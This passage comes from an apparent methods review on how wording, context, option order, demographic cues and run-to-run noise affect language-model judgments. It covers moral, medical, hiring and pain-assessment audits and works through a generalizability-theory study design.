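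Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question was asked mattered more than any edit to the story. The comparison is uneven, however, because the 100 dilemmas were split equally among four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. A representative sample would have produced fewer changed verdicts.

### Order and option labels

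A model judging between options may favour a position, such as the first, or a label, such as "A". Anand's comparisons of AI systems, described earlier, showed a position effect. To tell a position effect from a label effect, an investigator has to vary position and label separately.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, did this with models that are now old. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2". The first variation swapped the labels but left the descriptions in place, so the first description became Case 2. The second swapped the descriptions, and the third replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)". The table shows how often the answer changed.

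| Model | Labels exchanged | Descriptions exchanged | "(A)" and "(B)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 20% |

Mistral's answer rarely changed when the descriptions stayed in place but usually changed when they moved, which fits a model that usually picked by position. Llama 2 was more sensitive to the labels. Some changes must be noise, since the temperature was 0.6. Even a different separator between the instruction and the scenario changed 11% of the largest model's answers. The models did much better in scenarios without a real dilemma, where their accuracy stayed high across versions.

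These effects had distorted an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which compared models' moral preferences with people's. In its scenarios about species, Case 1 spared pets about three times as often as it spared humans. A model that leaned towards Case 1 regardless of who it spared would therefore have appeared to value pets more. After Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models no longer showed a clear preference on several questions.

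Two options can appear in only two orders, so averaging the results from both removes the order effect completely. Ten job candidates can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and an employer can try only a sample of them. Order is then a random facet, and the variance it adds to the average shrinks as the sample grows.

### How patients write

Irrelevant details in patients' messages can affect medical advice. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited about 200 messages from a set of synthetic cancer cases and a Reddit medical forum. They made nine versions of each, including two that changed or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and the small Llama 3 8B, answered each message three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

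The researchers measured how often the advice changed after an edit and subtracted how often it changed between repeated runs of the original. These are the remaining differences for five of the edits, in percentage points:

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
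| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Extra spaces carry no clinical information, so the 6.4 points for that edit are clearly error. Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is more likely to change the case itself. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of edit for a later dataset by telling a model to add words such as "really" and "very". A patient who reports "very bad pain" is describing worse pain than one who reports "bad pain".

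One way to decide which context should not change a verdict is to ask experts. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and five models answered the same three questions about original and edited messages. Three physicians assessed each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. On those cases, the edits lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

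This method is useful because nobody has to prove that two messages are medically equivalent. But a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same even if an edit changes the severity of a symptom. The method also cannot show that physicians are more stable than models, since it selects the cases on which the physicians were stable. The drop in accuracy understates the instability, because changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong.

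Human judgment also varies with presentation. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the 36 medical students who read the cases recommended fewer tests and more self-care when the same case was presented as an AI-generated conversation or summary, while the models' advice hardly changed. The students' response may have been reasonable, because a summary can leave out or play down a symptom. If so, the models should have changed their advice too.

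The direction of the effect also differed between two of these studies. The edits led models to recommend less care in *The Medium is the Message*, but often increased unnecessary care in *Sense and Sensitivity*. A clinic therefore cannot correct for a patient's style by adding a constant to the scores.

### Why a perfectly stable model can be useless

A model that gives every loan applicant a 78 has 100% agreement across contexts, but its scores don't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. The generalizability coefficient shows this because the signal variance σ²(c) is zero. The coefficient is therefore zero if there is any noise, and undefined (0/0) if there is none.

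Real models can come close to this. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma was the least affected by the edits but also the least accurate on the original messages. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most judging models detected unsafe content about equally well with and without irrelevant added material. That result is reassuring only if relevant material does change their verdicts.

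Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, measure both properties together. They distinguish the *purpose* of a question, which ought to affect the answer, from its phrasing, which ought not to. Write *v* for the numerical answer, *I* for the purpose and *p* for a particular phrasing of it. The variance of the answers then splits into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

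E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first part is the variance between the average answers to different purposes, the second is the variance between phrasings of the same purpose, and the third is the variance between runs of the same phrasing. Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to 1: *purpose sensitivity* (PS), *articulation sensitivity* (AS) and *model uncertainty* (MU). The ratio PS / (PS + AS) is the share of the non-random variation that comes from purpose. In the terms of generalizability theory, PS is the signal, AS combines the main effect of phrasing with its interaction with the case, and MU is the run component.

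The researchers asked five open-weight models 15 everyday questions, such as how many 10-foot trucks it takes to move a given number of boxes. Each question had three variants, in this case 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. Another model translated each variant through two other languages and back into English to vary the phrasing. The researchers kept the 50 most varied phrasings of each variant and collected 50 answers to each phrasing at temperature 1, for a total of 7,500 answers per question from each model.

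| Model, truck question | PS | AS | MU | PS / (PS + AS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.928 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.805 | 0.023 | 0.173 | 0.97 |

Phrasing accounted for less than 5% of the variance in both models, so a test of phrasing alone would have made both look acceptable, even though the smaller model's answers barely depended on how many boxes there were. Across all the questions, the 70B model usually had the highest purpose sensitivity, and its ratio was the highest in every subject area except personal finance, though Kunievsky and Evans describe its advantage as often modest. For all five models, variation between runs was on average the largest share of the variance, partly because many of the questions have no single right answer.

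Purpose sensitivity depends on which purposes the researchers choose. Asking about 450, 500 and 550 boxes would have lowered it, for the same reason that similar applicants lower a reliability figure. Purpose sensitivity also does not measure whether the answers are right, so a model that recommended fewer trucks for more boxes could have the same score as one that recommended more.

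## Demographic cues and the gap between groups

A name on an application can move the scores a judging model gives individual applicants up or down, and it can lower one group's scores on average. These effects need to be measured separately because a model can show a large effect of one kind and none of the other.

### Changes to one verdict and differences between groups

Suppose an auditor submits each application under a White-sounding and a Black-sounding name, and scores don't vary between runs. When the name sounds Black, one hypothetical model adds five points to half of the applications and subtracts five from the other half. The average gap between the groups is zero, but every applicant's score depends on the name. A second model subtracts one point from every application with a Black-sounding name, which changes each score only slightly but puts all Black applicants at a disadvantage.

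An applicant who wants to know whether a score reflects the application should treat the demographic cue as a source of error, like the prompt's wording. A common measure is how often the decision changes when the name changes, but this needs to be compared with how often the decision changes when an identical request is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made this kind of comparison by having models assess pain in written cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Across 102 combinations of model configuration, type of cue and outcome, changing the patient's identity changed the answer slightly more often than repeating the identical request did. The median excess was 0.5 percentage points and the largest was 4.2.

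The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as more scores are compared, even if they differ only by noise. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) did not account for this in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, in which models judged invented job applicants, borrowers and patients under names that signalled six combinations of race and gender. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two identical runs, and took the ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. Normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two. A suitable baseline would be the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs under one name.

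An auditor looking for discrimination measures the gap between groups by averaging the signed differences, so upward and downward changes cancel out. Verdicts can therefore change often without producing a gap, or change rarely and still produce one.

### Groups as fixed levels and names as a random sample

An auditor who compares Black and White applicants is interested only in those two groups, so group is a fixed facet. Name is a random facet, because "Jamal" and "Lakisha" stand for many other names that real applicants have. Each name belongs to one group, so names are nested within groups, and particular dialects are too.

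Write *g* for the group, *n:g* for a name within its group and *k* for the context. For one judging model, a score is then

X = μ + c + w + k + g + n:g + gc + gw + gk + e

where *c* is the case, *w* the wording, and *e* collects the remaining interactions and the variation between runs. The terms that involve the group or the name are:

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | The average gap | Applications with Black-sounding names score lower |
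| n:g | The effect of one name compared with others in its group | "Greg" scores lower than "Todd" |
| gc | A gap that differs between cases | Weak applications lose more than strong ones |
| gw | A gap that differs between wordings | One paraphrase of the instruction produces a larger gap than another |
| gk | A gap that differs between contexts | The gap appears once the request describes the company |

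The interactions matter because an average gap near zero can hide gaps in opposite directions. If a model favours one group among strong applications and the other among weak ones, *g* may be zero while *gc* is large.

Averaging over many names removes the effects of individual names, but not the effects of anything a group's names have in common. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals only one attribute. When Morla and colleagues tested how their names were perceived, perceived social class closely followed the intended race. A gap between such names is therefore a response to race and class together, however many names the auditor uses.

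### A small share of the variance can change who is shortlisted

A source's share of the variance was a reasonable guide to its importance in the earlier studies of wording and of the judging model, but it can be very misleading when the question is the gap between groups.

In an invented set of scores with a total variance of 1.45, two equally large groups differ by 0.10 points on average. Each group's mean lies 0.05 points from the overall mean, so the gap adds 0.10²/4, or 0.0025, to the variance. That is about 0.2% of the total, and most analysts would dismiss a component that small.

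Suppose an employer shortlists everyone who scores above the overall mean. If the scores are normally distributed, about 51.7% of one group and 48.3% of the other are shortlisted, a difference of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants in each group, about 330 more people from the favoured group make the shortlist. If only about 10% of applicants reach the cut score, the rates are 10.7% and 9.3%. The difference in percentage points is smaller, but members of the lower-scoring group are now about 14% less likely to be shortlisted, compared with 6% when the cut was at the mean.

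The two measures diverge because the variance depends on the square of the gap, while the difference in shortlisting rates is roughly proportional to the gap. Halving the gap would reduce its contribution to the variance to a quarter, but would reduce the difference in rates only to about half.

Morla and colleagues found this pattern in real verdicts. Demographic group accounted for at most 0.74% of the variance in scores in any of 34 combinations of model, task and prompting condition. In one of them, however, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of job applications with White male names and 64.6% of the same applications with Black female names. Each group had 24 applications, run twice, so the model advanced 24 of 48 in one group and 31 of 48 in the other, and chance may have made the difference larger. The scores in that combination also differed between groups by more than chance could easily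 explain.

The researchers no longer emphasise the variance share, because its denominator depends on which applications they chose. Differences between the invented applicants made up at least 77% of the variance. In the four combinations with reliable differences, all in hiring, white male names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

Two groups with the same average score can still be treated unequally if the spread of their scores differs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* describes how the hiring benchmark JobFair separates bias in the level of scores from bias in their spread. Suppose two groups have the same average, but the standard deviation is 1.2 in one and 1.3 in the other. If 10% of the first group reach a cutoff score, about 12% of the second group would reach it.

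### One name per group is too few

Suppose the effects of individual names within a group have a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1 points. An auditor who uses one name per group measures the gap plus the difference between the two names' own effects. That difference has a variance of 0.02. The standard error of the gap is therefore at least 0.14 however many runs the auditor does, which is larger than the 0.10 gap in the example above.

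If every case appears under every name, the variance of the estimated gap is

σ²(d)/n_c + 2σ²(n:g)/n_n + 2σ²(cn:g)/(n_c n_n) + 2σ²(r)/(n_c n_n n_r)

Here n_c is the number of cases, n_n the number of names per group and n_r the number of runs. σ²(d) measures how much the gap varies from case to case, and σ²(cn:g) measures how much the effect of a particular name varies from case to case. Adding cases shrinks every term except the second, which shrinks only with more names. With 20 names per group, the second term is 0.02/20 = 0.001, which alone gives a standard error of about 0.03. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10, the auditor would need at least 16 names per group, even with unlimited cases and runs.

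Young and Matthews's audit shows that a single name can change the measured gap between groups. In one part, they used two names for each combination of race and sex, and compared every other identity with a White man. When the White man was named Greg Baker, Gemma 3 12B rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than his on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, but when he was named Todd Walsh in the same cases, the difference was 0.01. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have concluded that the model rates White men's pain lower than other patients'. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the five names per group in their own study were too few to separate the effect of a group from the effects of its names.

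### Different kinds of cue give different gaps

Names are one kind of cue. A user may also state their race or gender, write in a dialect, or reveal their group in an earlier conversation. Each kind of cue can signal any group, so the kind of cue is a facet crossed with group, unlike individual names, which are nested within group. If the kinds were interchangeable, they would all produce about the same gap between groups.

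Manuel Tonneau and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (January 2026). They used 501 questions in which people ask whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone has treated them illegally. The right answers do not depend on race or gender. Combining variations of these questions with the cues produced 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

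For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue shifted the average answer from the answer without any cue. Across questions, the shifts for Black and White users under the same kind of cue had a correlation of about 0.98. The shifts for users of one race under different kinds of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. The pattern of answers therefore depended more on how a prompt signalled identity than on which race it signalled.

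A correlation of 0.98 does not show that the model treated the two groups equally. If it recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation could still be perfect. The correlation is also high partly because of what the two prompts share. For instance, a note that gives the user's name adds the same text whether the name is Tyrone or Todd.

The choice of names mattered little once the researchers averaged over enough of them. They used three lists with little overlap, each containing 50 names per combination of race and gender. The resulting shifts correlated at about 0.99 between lists. Shifts from names and explicit statements correlated fairly well, at 0.84. Shifts from African American English had the lowest correlation with those from the other cues, at 0.49.

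The direction of the gap also changed. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender. An audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion about the gap's direction than the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, and many of the gaps for names and earlier conversations were close to zero, so some of these disagreements are between small effects.

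One reason for the differences is that the models often do not pick up on the cue. The researchers asked the models to guess the race of users whose prompts contained a cue for a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B answers "Black" | GPT-5.2 answers "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

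A null result from an audit of names could therefore mean that the model treats Black and White users equally, or that it did not detect the difference in race. In seven of the nine combinations, the race the model inferred helped predict its answer, and in those seven the inferred race had a larger effect than the race the researchers had tried to signal.

Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to group. Earlier conversations made prompts harder to read, while the dialect version made them easier, and reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from the dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it must have been responding to the language itself. The comparison is also asymmetric because the researchers compared African American English with standard English rather than with a dialect that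 marks the speaker as White.

There are only four kinds of cue and they differ a lot, so it makes more sense to treat them as fixed than as a sample. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of a pooled figure. An employer whose applicants submit résumés in standard English would then look mainly at the results for names, and a chatbot company at those for dialect and earlier conversations.

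### Two large audits that found little or no gap

Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 applications per field and 40 full names, and sent 40,726 requests to five current models. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications.

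The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two false positives on average even if no gap existed, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 differences was statistically significant.

This does not show that every gap is zero. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both intervals exclude zero before the correction. The limits on how large a gap could be are more informative. In hiring, the data rule out a rating gap of more than 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 that Lukk reported for aid. The ratings in the other two fields also exclude a gap of that size.

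For rankings, the evidence is strong only in hiring. After seeing the first results, Vohra and Ravikiran had all five models rank another 600 sets of four applicants. They could then rule out a gap larger than 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the published gap of 0.067. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps they could reliably have detected were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a gap as large as the published one. They also checked the method by adding artificial gaps to the triage data. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

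The limit for hiring rankings depends on how the researchers handled names. When they let names vary at random in the model, the software could not separate that variation from the effect of race, and the interval became five times wider. Their final calculation leaves out the variation between names, so the limit applies most safely to the 40 names they tested. An earlier estimate suggested that names hardly differed, but it was based on only five names for each combination of race and gender.

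When four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked in an open question what such requests were for, the models described 89% as tests of fairness or bias. A tie between otherwise identical applications does not show how a model would rank real applicants, who always differ in other ways. The researchers therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level. The models described only 2% of these as fairness tests.

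The position of an application in the list had a clearer effect than any name. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The interval for the difference includes zero, so it is unclear which effect is larger. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, the position effect can also create a gap between groups by favoring any group whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

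Vohra and Ravikiran's own study also produced a false gap. They reworded the instruction for a subset of the hiring applications, and under one of the new versions Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But the schedule that matched names to applications had given the Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. Crossing groups with cases avoids this problem. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording on the gap fell to 0.01 points.

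Young and Matthews's pain audit, published in November 2026, also found little evidence of a gap. They collected 58,080 answers from 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 that clinicians had written for an earlier study. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the model rated pain higher or offered opioids more often for a Black patient than for a White man. Human clinicians, by contrast, tend to give White patients more pain treatment than others with similar complaints.

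The audit puts much tighter limits on possible gaps in pain ratings than in opioid offers. On the clinicians' cases, every difference in ratings was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point out of ten. The corresponding margin for opioid offers was 16 percentage points, and a gap that large would matter a great deal to patients. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man opioids at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to be offered them more often.

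A trial version of the audit included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Their answers therefore could not differ between groups, even if they would have differed without the rating. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main study.

For an individual patient, the choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. The share of answers that gave the White man the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, although the configurations also differed in provider and software.

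### Language markers and realistic context

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did find consistent gaps between groups. They wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They then added a section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. They wrote five versions of this section for each of the eight groups, which gave 4,000 résumés with the section and 100 without it. Eighteen models either chose between a résumé with the section and the same one without it, or scored each résumé separately.

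The section usually helped, whichever group it suggested, but it helped some groups more than others. In occupations without a clear gender majority, Chinese versions won 64.8% of comparisons, Caucasian versions 60.8%, Malay versions 59.3% and Indian versions 58.0%. Across all jobs, the average difference between the best and worst of the eight groups was about 6.5 percentage points when the models gave no explanation. Noise inflates this difference, for the same reason as in Morla and colleagues' early draft. But the groups ranked in a similar order in model after model, which noise would not produce.

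The added details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club might reasonably impress an employer more than gardening. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a test with four models in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four, but the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini to 0.8 for Mistral Small. None of the job advertisements required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore could still value Mandarin. The Caucasian versions also listed two languages besides English, while most Malay and Indian ones listed only one, so part of the Caucasian advantage may come from listing more languages.

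The gap depended little on the wording of the instruction. With the same four models, the researchers removed a request to use the full range of scores, or replaced it with a request to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between groups in how often they reached the top score fell from 6.7 percentage points to 6.4 with the first change and 6.1 with the second. A Malay or Indian group came last in seven of the eight reworded tests. Asking for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the gap in head-to-head choices, which narrowed for nine models and widened for nine.

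*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a strong interaction between group and context. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to invite candidates for an interview, and always included an instruction not to discriminate. With a short, simple request, the racial gap was close to zero. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to show gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

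The gap disappeared when these three models had to reason step by step before deciding. It returned when the instruction also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The gap also varied between four versions of the anti-discrimination instruction and reached 15 points in the worst combination. An auditor who tested only the simple request would have found no problem, even with more names or more runs.

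Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, which were one possible cause. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's written reasoning mentioned either.

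In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from one of four universities. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. With only two universities per group, as with only two names, the models could have been responding to something other than race, such as the reputation of one university. To check, they located the pattern of activity inside each open-weight model that distinguishes Black from White names, and set it to a neutral value. This greatly reduced the gap between the universities, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. Across all their tests, adjusting the patterns for race and gender kept gaps below 2.5 percentage points.

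These findings are compatible with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who used minimal requests with no description of an employer and so did not test what effect such a description would have. The models are also not all biased in the same direction. Black candidates or patients did better in several of the American tests, while in Singapore the models favoured the Chinese majority and Caucasians over the Malay and Indian minorities.

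### Spelling errors and other false signs of bias

A model that changes its verdict when a name changes may also do so after almost any other edit. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models ranking résumés for a job opening could be as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones. An auditor can check for this by replacing names with others from the same group. Vohra and Ravikiran included rankings with invented groups whose names all signalled the same race and gender, to see how large a gap their method would report when none existed.

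Errors in the text can also push verdicts in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied models that judge whether writing is biased. They used 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two people with names from different countries work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The model decides whether the answer picks one of the two people or neither. Picking either person counts as bias, since the question gives no grounds for choosing.

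The researchers then added typing errors, informal spelling or missing punctuation without changing what the answers meant. With all three combined at a realistic level, Llama 3.1 8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 2.1%. The changes were lopsided, particularly for Llama. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as the reverse, depending on the model and the type of noise. The two kinds of change were closer to balanced in models that were more robust to noise. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole passage to recognise that an answer takes no side, while a single legible name can be enough for it to judge that the answer does.

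The study's results suggest how a gap could arise between groups of writers, although it did not compare such groups. For example, a moderation system might wrongly flag 2% of neutral posts with clean spelling and 10% of those with many errors. If 10% of one group's posts contain many errors and 40% of another's do, perhaps because more of its members write in a second language, the system would wrongly flag 2.8% of the first group's neutral posts and 5.2% of the second's. This gap would arise even if the model had no information about who wrote each post, so hiding the writers' names would not change it. Correcting the spelling before the model processes the posts should narrow it.

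## One study that separates all four sources

The studies described so far used different cases, models and combinations of facets, so they cannot show whether wording, context, demographic cues or chance variation between runs matters most for any one decision. Finding out requires testing the same cases under all four kinds of change. Suppose an employer wants a language model to score job applications from 0 to 10, and will interview the highest-scoring applicants.

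### Sixty applications and 43,200 requests

The employer takes 60 past applications, removes the names, and sends each one to the model under every combination of these conditions:

| Facet | Levels | Fixed or random | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 60 | Random (object of measurement) | Past applications for the job |
| Wording | 6 | Random | Instructions with the same criteria and scale |
| Context | 4 | Random | Application alone, after a company description, after another application, after an unrelated chat |
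| Group | 2 | Fixed | Black and White applicants |
| Name | 5 per group | Random, nested in group | Names that signal the group |
| Run | 3 per cell | Random, nested in cell | Identical requests |
| Judging model | 1 | Fixed | The model the employer plans to use |

This takes 60 × 6 × 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 43,200 requests. The applications should be as varied as those the employer normally receives, since the reliability figures depend on how much the cases differ.

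Context is a random facet only if the employer might put other material of the same sort around an application. If every real request will include the company description, the study should include it in every prompt and drop the other three contexts.

To prepare the wordings, Kishore recommends settling the scoring criteria first and then varying only irrelevant features, such as the order in which the instruction describes the score levels. Two experts should confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection starts.

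The employer should start a new conversation for each request and send the requests in random order, so that the effect of a model update partway through is not mistaken for a difference between groups.

### The model and the effects it separates

With *c* for case, *w* for wording, *k* for context, *g* for group, *n:g* for a name within its group and *r* for run, each score is

X = μ + c + w + k + g + n:g + cw + ck + wk + cn:g + gc + gw + gk + h + r

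Here *h* stands for the other 11 interactions. One of them is *cwk*, an effect that a wording has on particular applications only in a particular context.

If a facet has only one level, some of these effects become inseparable:

| Only one | Effects that merge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Name per group | g with n:g, gc with cn:g | The gap between groups may be a difference between two names |
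| Wording | c with cw, k with wk, g with gw | The wording's preference for certain applications counts as signal |
| Context | c with ck, w with wk, g with gk | A gap specific to this context looks general, or a gap in other contexts goes unnoticed |
| Run per cell | r with the interaction of case, wording, context and name | Chance variation looks the same as a lasting effect |
| Judging model | c with cm, w with wm, and so on | The results apply only to this model |

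The last row applies to the employer's study, which is acceptable as long as the employer makes no claims about other models.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a judging model whose scores depend on the wording but never vary between runs. Repeating one wording would suggest perfect reliability. Crossing 210 answers with three wordings gave a wording component of 0.177 and a dependability coefficient of 0.865, averaged over 200 simulations.

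*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how small changes to a prompt affect test results, illustrates the problem with runs. Its main analysis has components for test items and prompt changes but not for runs, so the paper treats the prompt component as an upper limit.

Even when a facet has several levels, the effects of two features cannot be separated if the features always change together. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models assign one of two equally qualified nurses, a man and a woman, to each of 24 home-care tasks. In the 16 tasks that did not involve intimate care, the models chose Candidate A in all 288 answers, although they rated the two nurses as equally suitable in 285. Each nurse was Candidate A half the time, so gender could not explain the choice. But Candidate A was always first in the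 list, first in the rating instructions, and the sample answer in the response format, so the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the study had a similar problem, because the versions differed in descriptive words as well as in names and pronouns, with men more often described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". A second experiment therefore used 300 of the résumés and combined each set of names and pronouns with each set of descriptions. When the models had the role of an ordinary recruiter, the male names and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of the four models tested. In those three,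 they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

### Invented components and what they imply

The following variances are invented. They add up to 1.45, the total variance in the earlier shortlisting example. They leave out the 0.10-point gap between groups, which would add only 0.0025.

| Component | Invented variance | Type of error |
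|---|---|---|
| Case | 1.00 | None (signal) |
| Wording | 0.03 | Absolute only |
| Case × wording | 0.08 | Relative and absolute |
| Context | 0.05 | Absolute only |
| Case × context | 0.12 | Relative and absolute |
| Name within group | 0.01 | Absolute only |
| Case × name | 0.04 | Relative and absolute |
| Residual | 0.12 | Relative and absolute |

For a single request, the relative error variance is 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.36, so Eρ² is 1/1.36, or 0.74. The three main effects add 0.09, which brings the absolute error variance to 0.45, so Φ is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Comparing runs of a single wording, context and name would give a coefficient of (1.00 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.04)/1.36, or 0.91, because all three interactions would count as signal.

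If the employer can afford three requests per application, the result depends on what changes between them:

| Three requests per application | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, context and name | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Three wordings | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Three contexts | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| New wording and context each time | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| New wording, context and name each time | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Changing everything at once works best because each request then samples every effect anew, so averaging the three scores divides all the error variance by three. The employer could not tell from those scores whether a difference came from the wording or the context, but a hiring decision only requires that the errors average out. In a similar example from Brennan, an exam has three essay questions, and using different markers for each question instead of the same two for all three raises the generalizability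 coefficient from 0.74 to 0.76 without any extra marking.

These coefficients assume that all applications have the same name, or the same set of names. In practice, applicants have their own names, so the main effect of name also changes the ranking. This would lower the coefficient for a single request to 1/1.37, or 0.73. The employer could avoid both this error and the interaction between case and name by removing names before scoring.

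The example leaves out the interactions of wording with context and of names with either, all interactions among three or more facets, and everything that involves the group. If part of the residual comes from an interaction, repeated runs will help less than they do in the table. Suppose 0.04 of the 0.12 comes from the interaction between case, wording and context. Three runs would then give 0.77 instead of 0.78, while three wordings would still give 0.82.

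Evidence on the size of such interactions is mixed. In Messing's safety data, each three-way interaction tested accounted for less than 2% of the variance. In Kishore's simulation, the three-way interaction was larger than the interaction between case and wording (0.072 against 0.052).

### How to cut the number of requests

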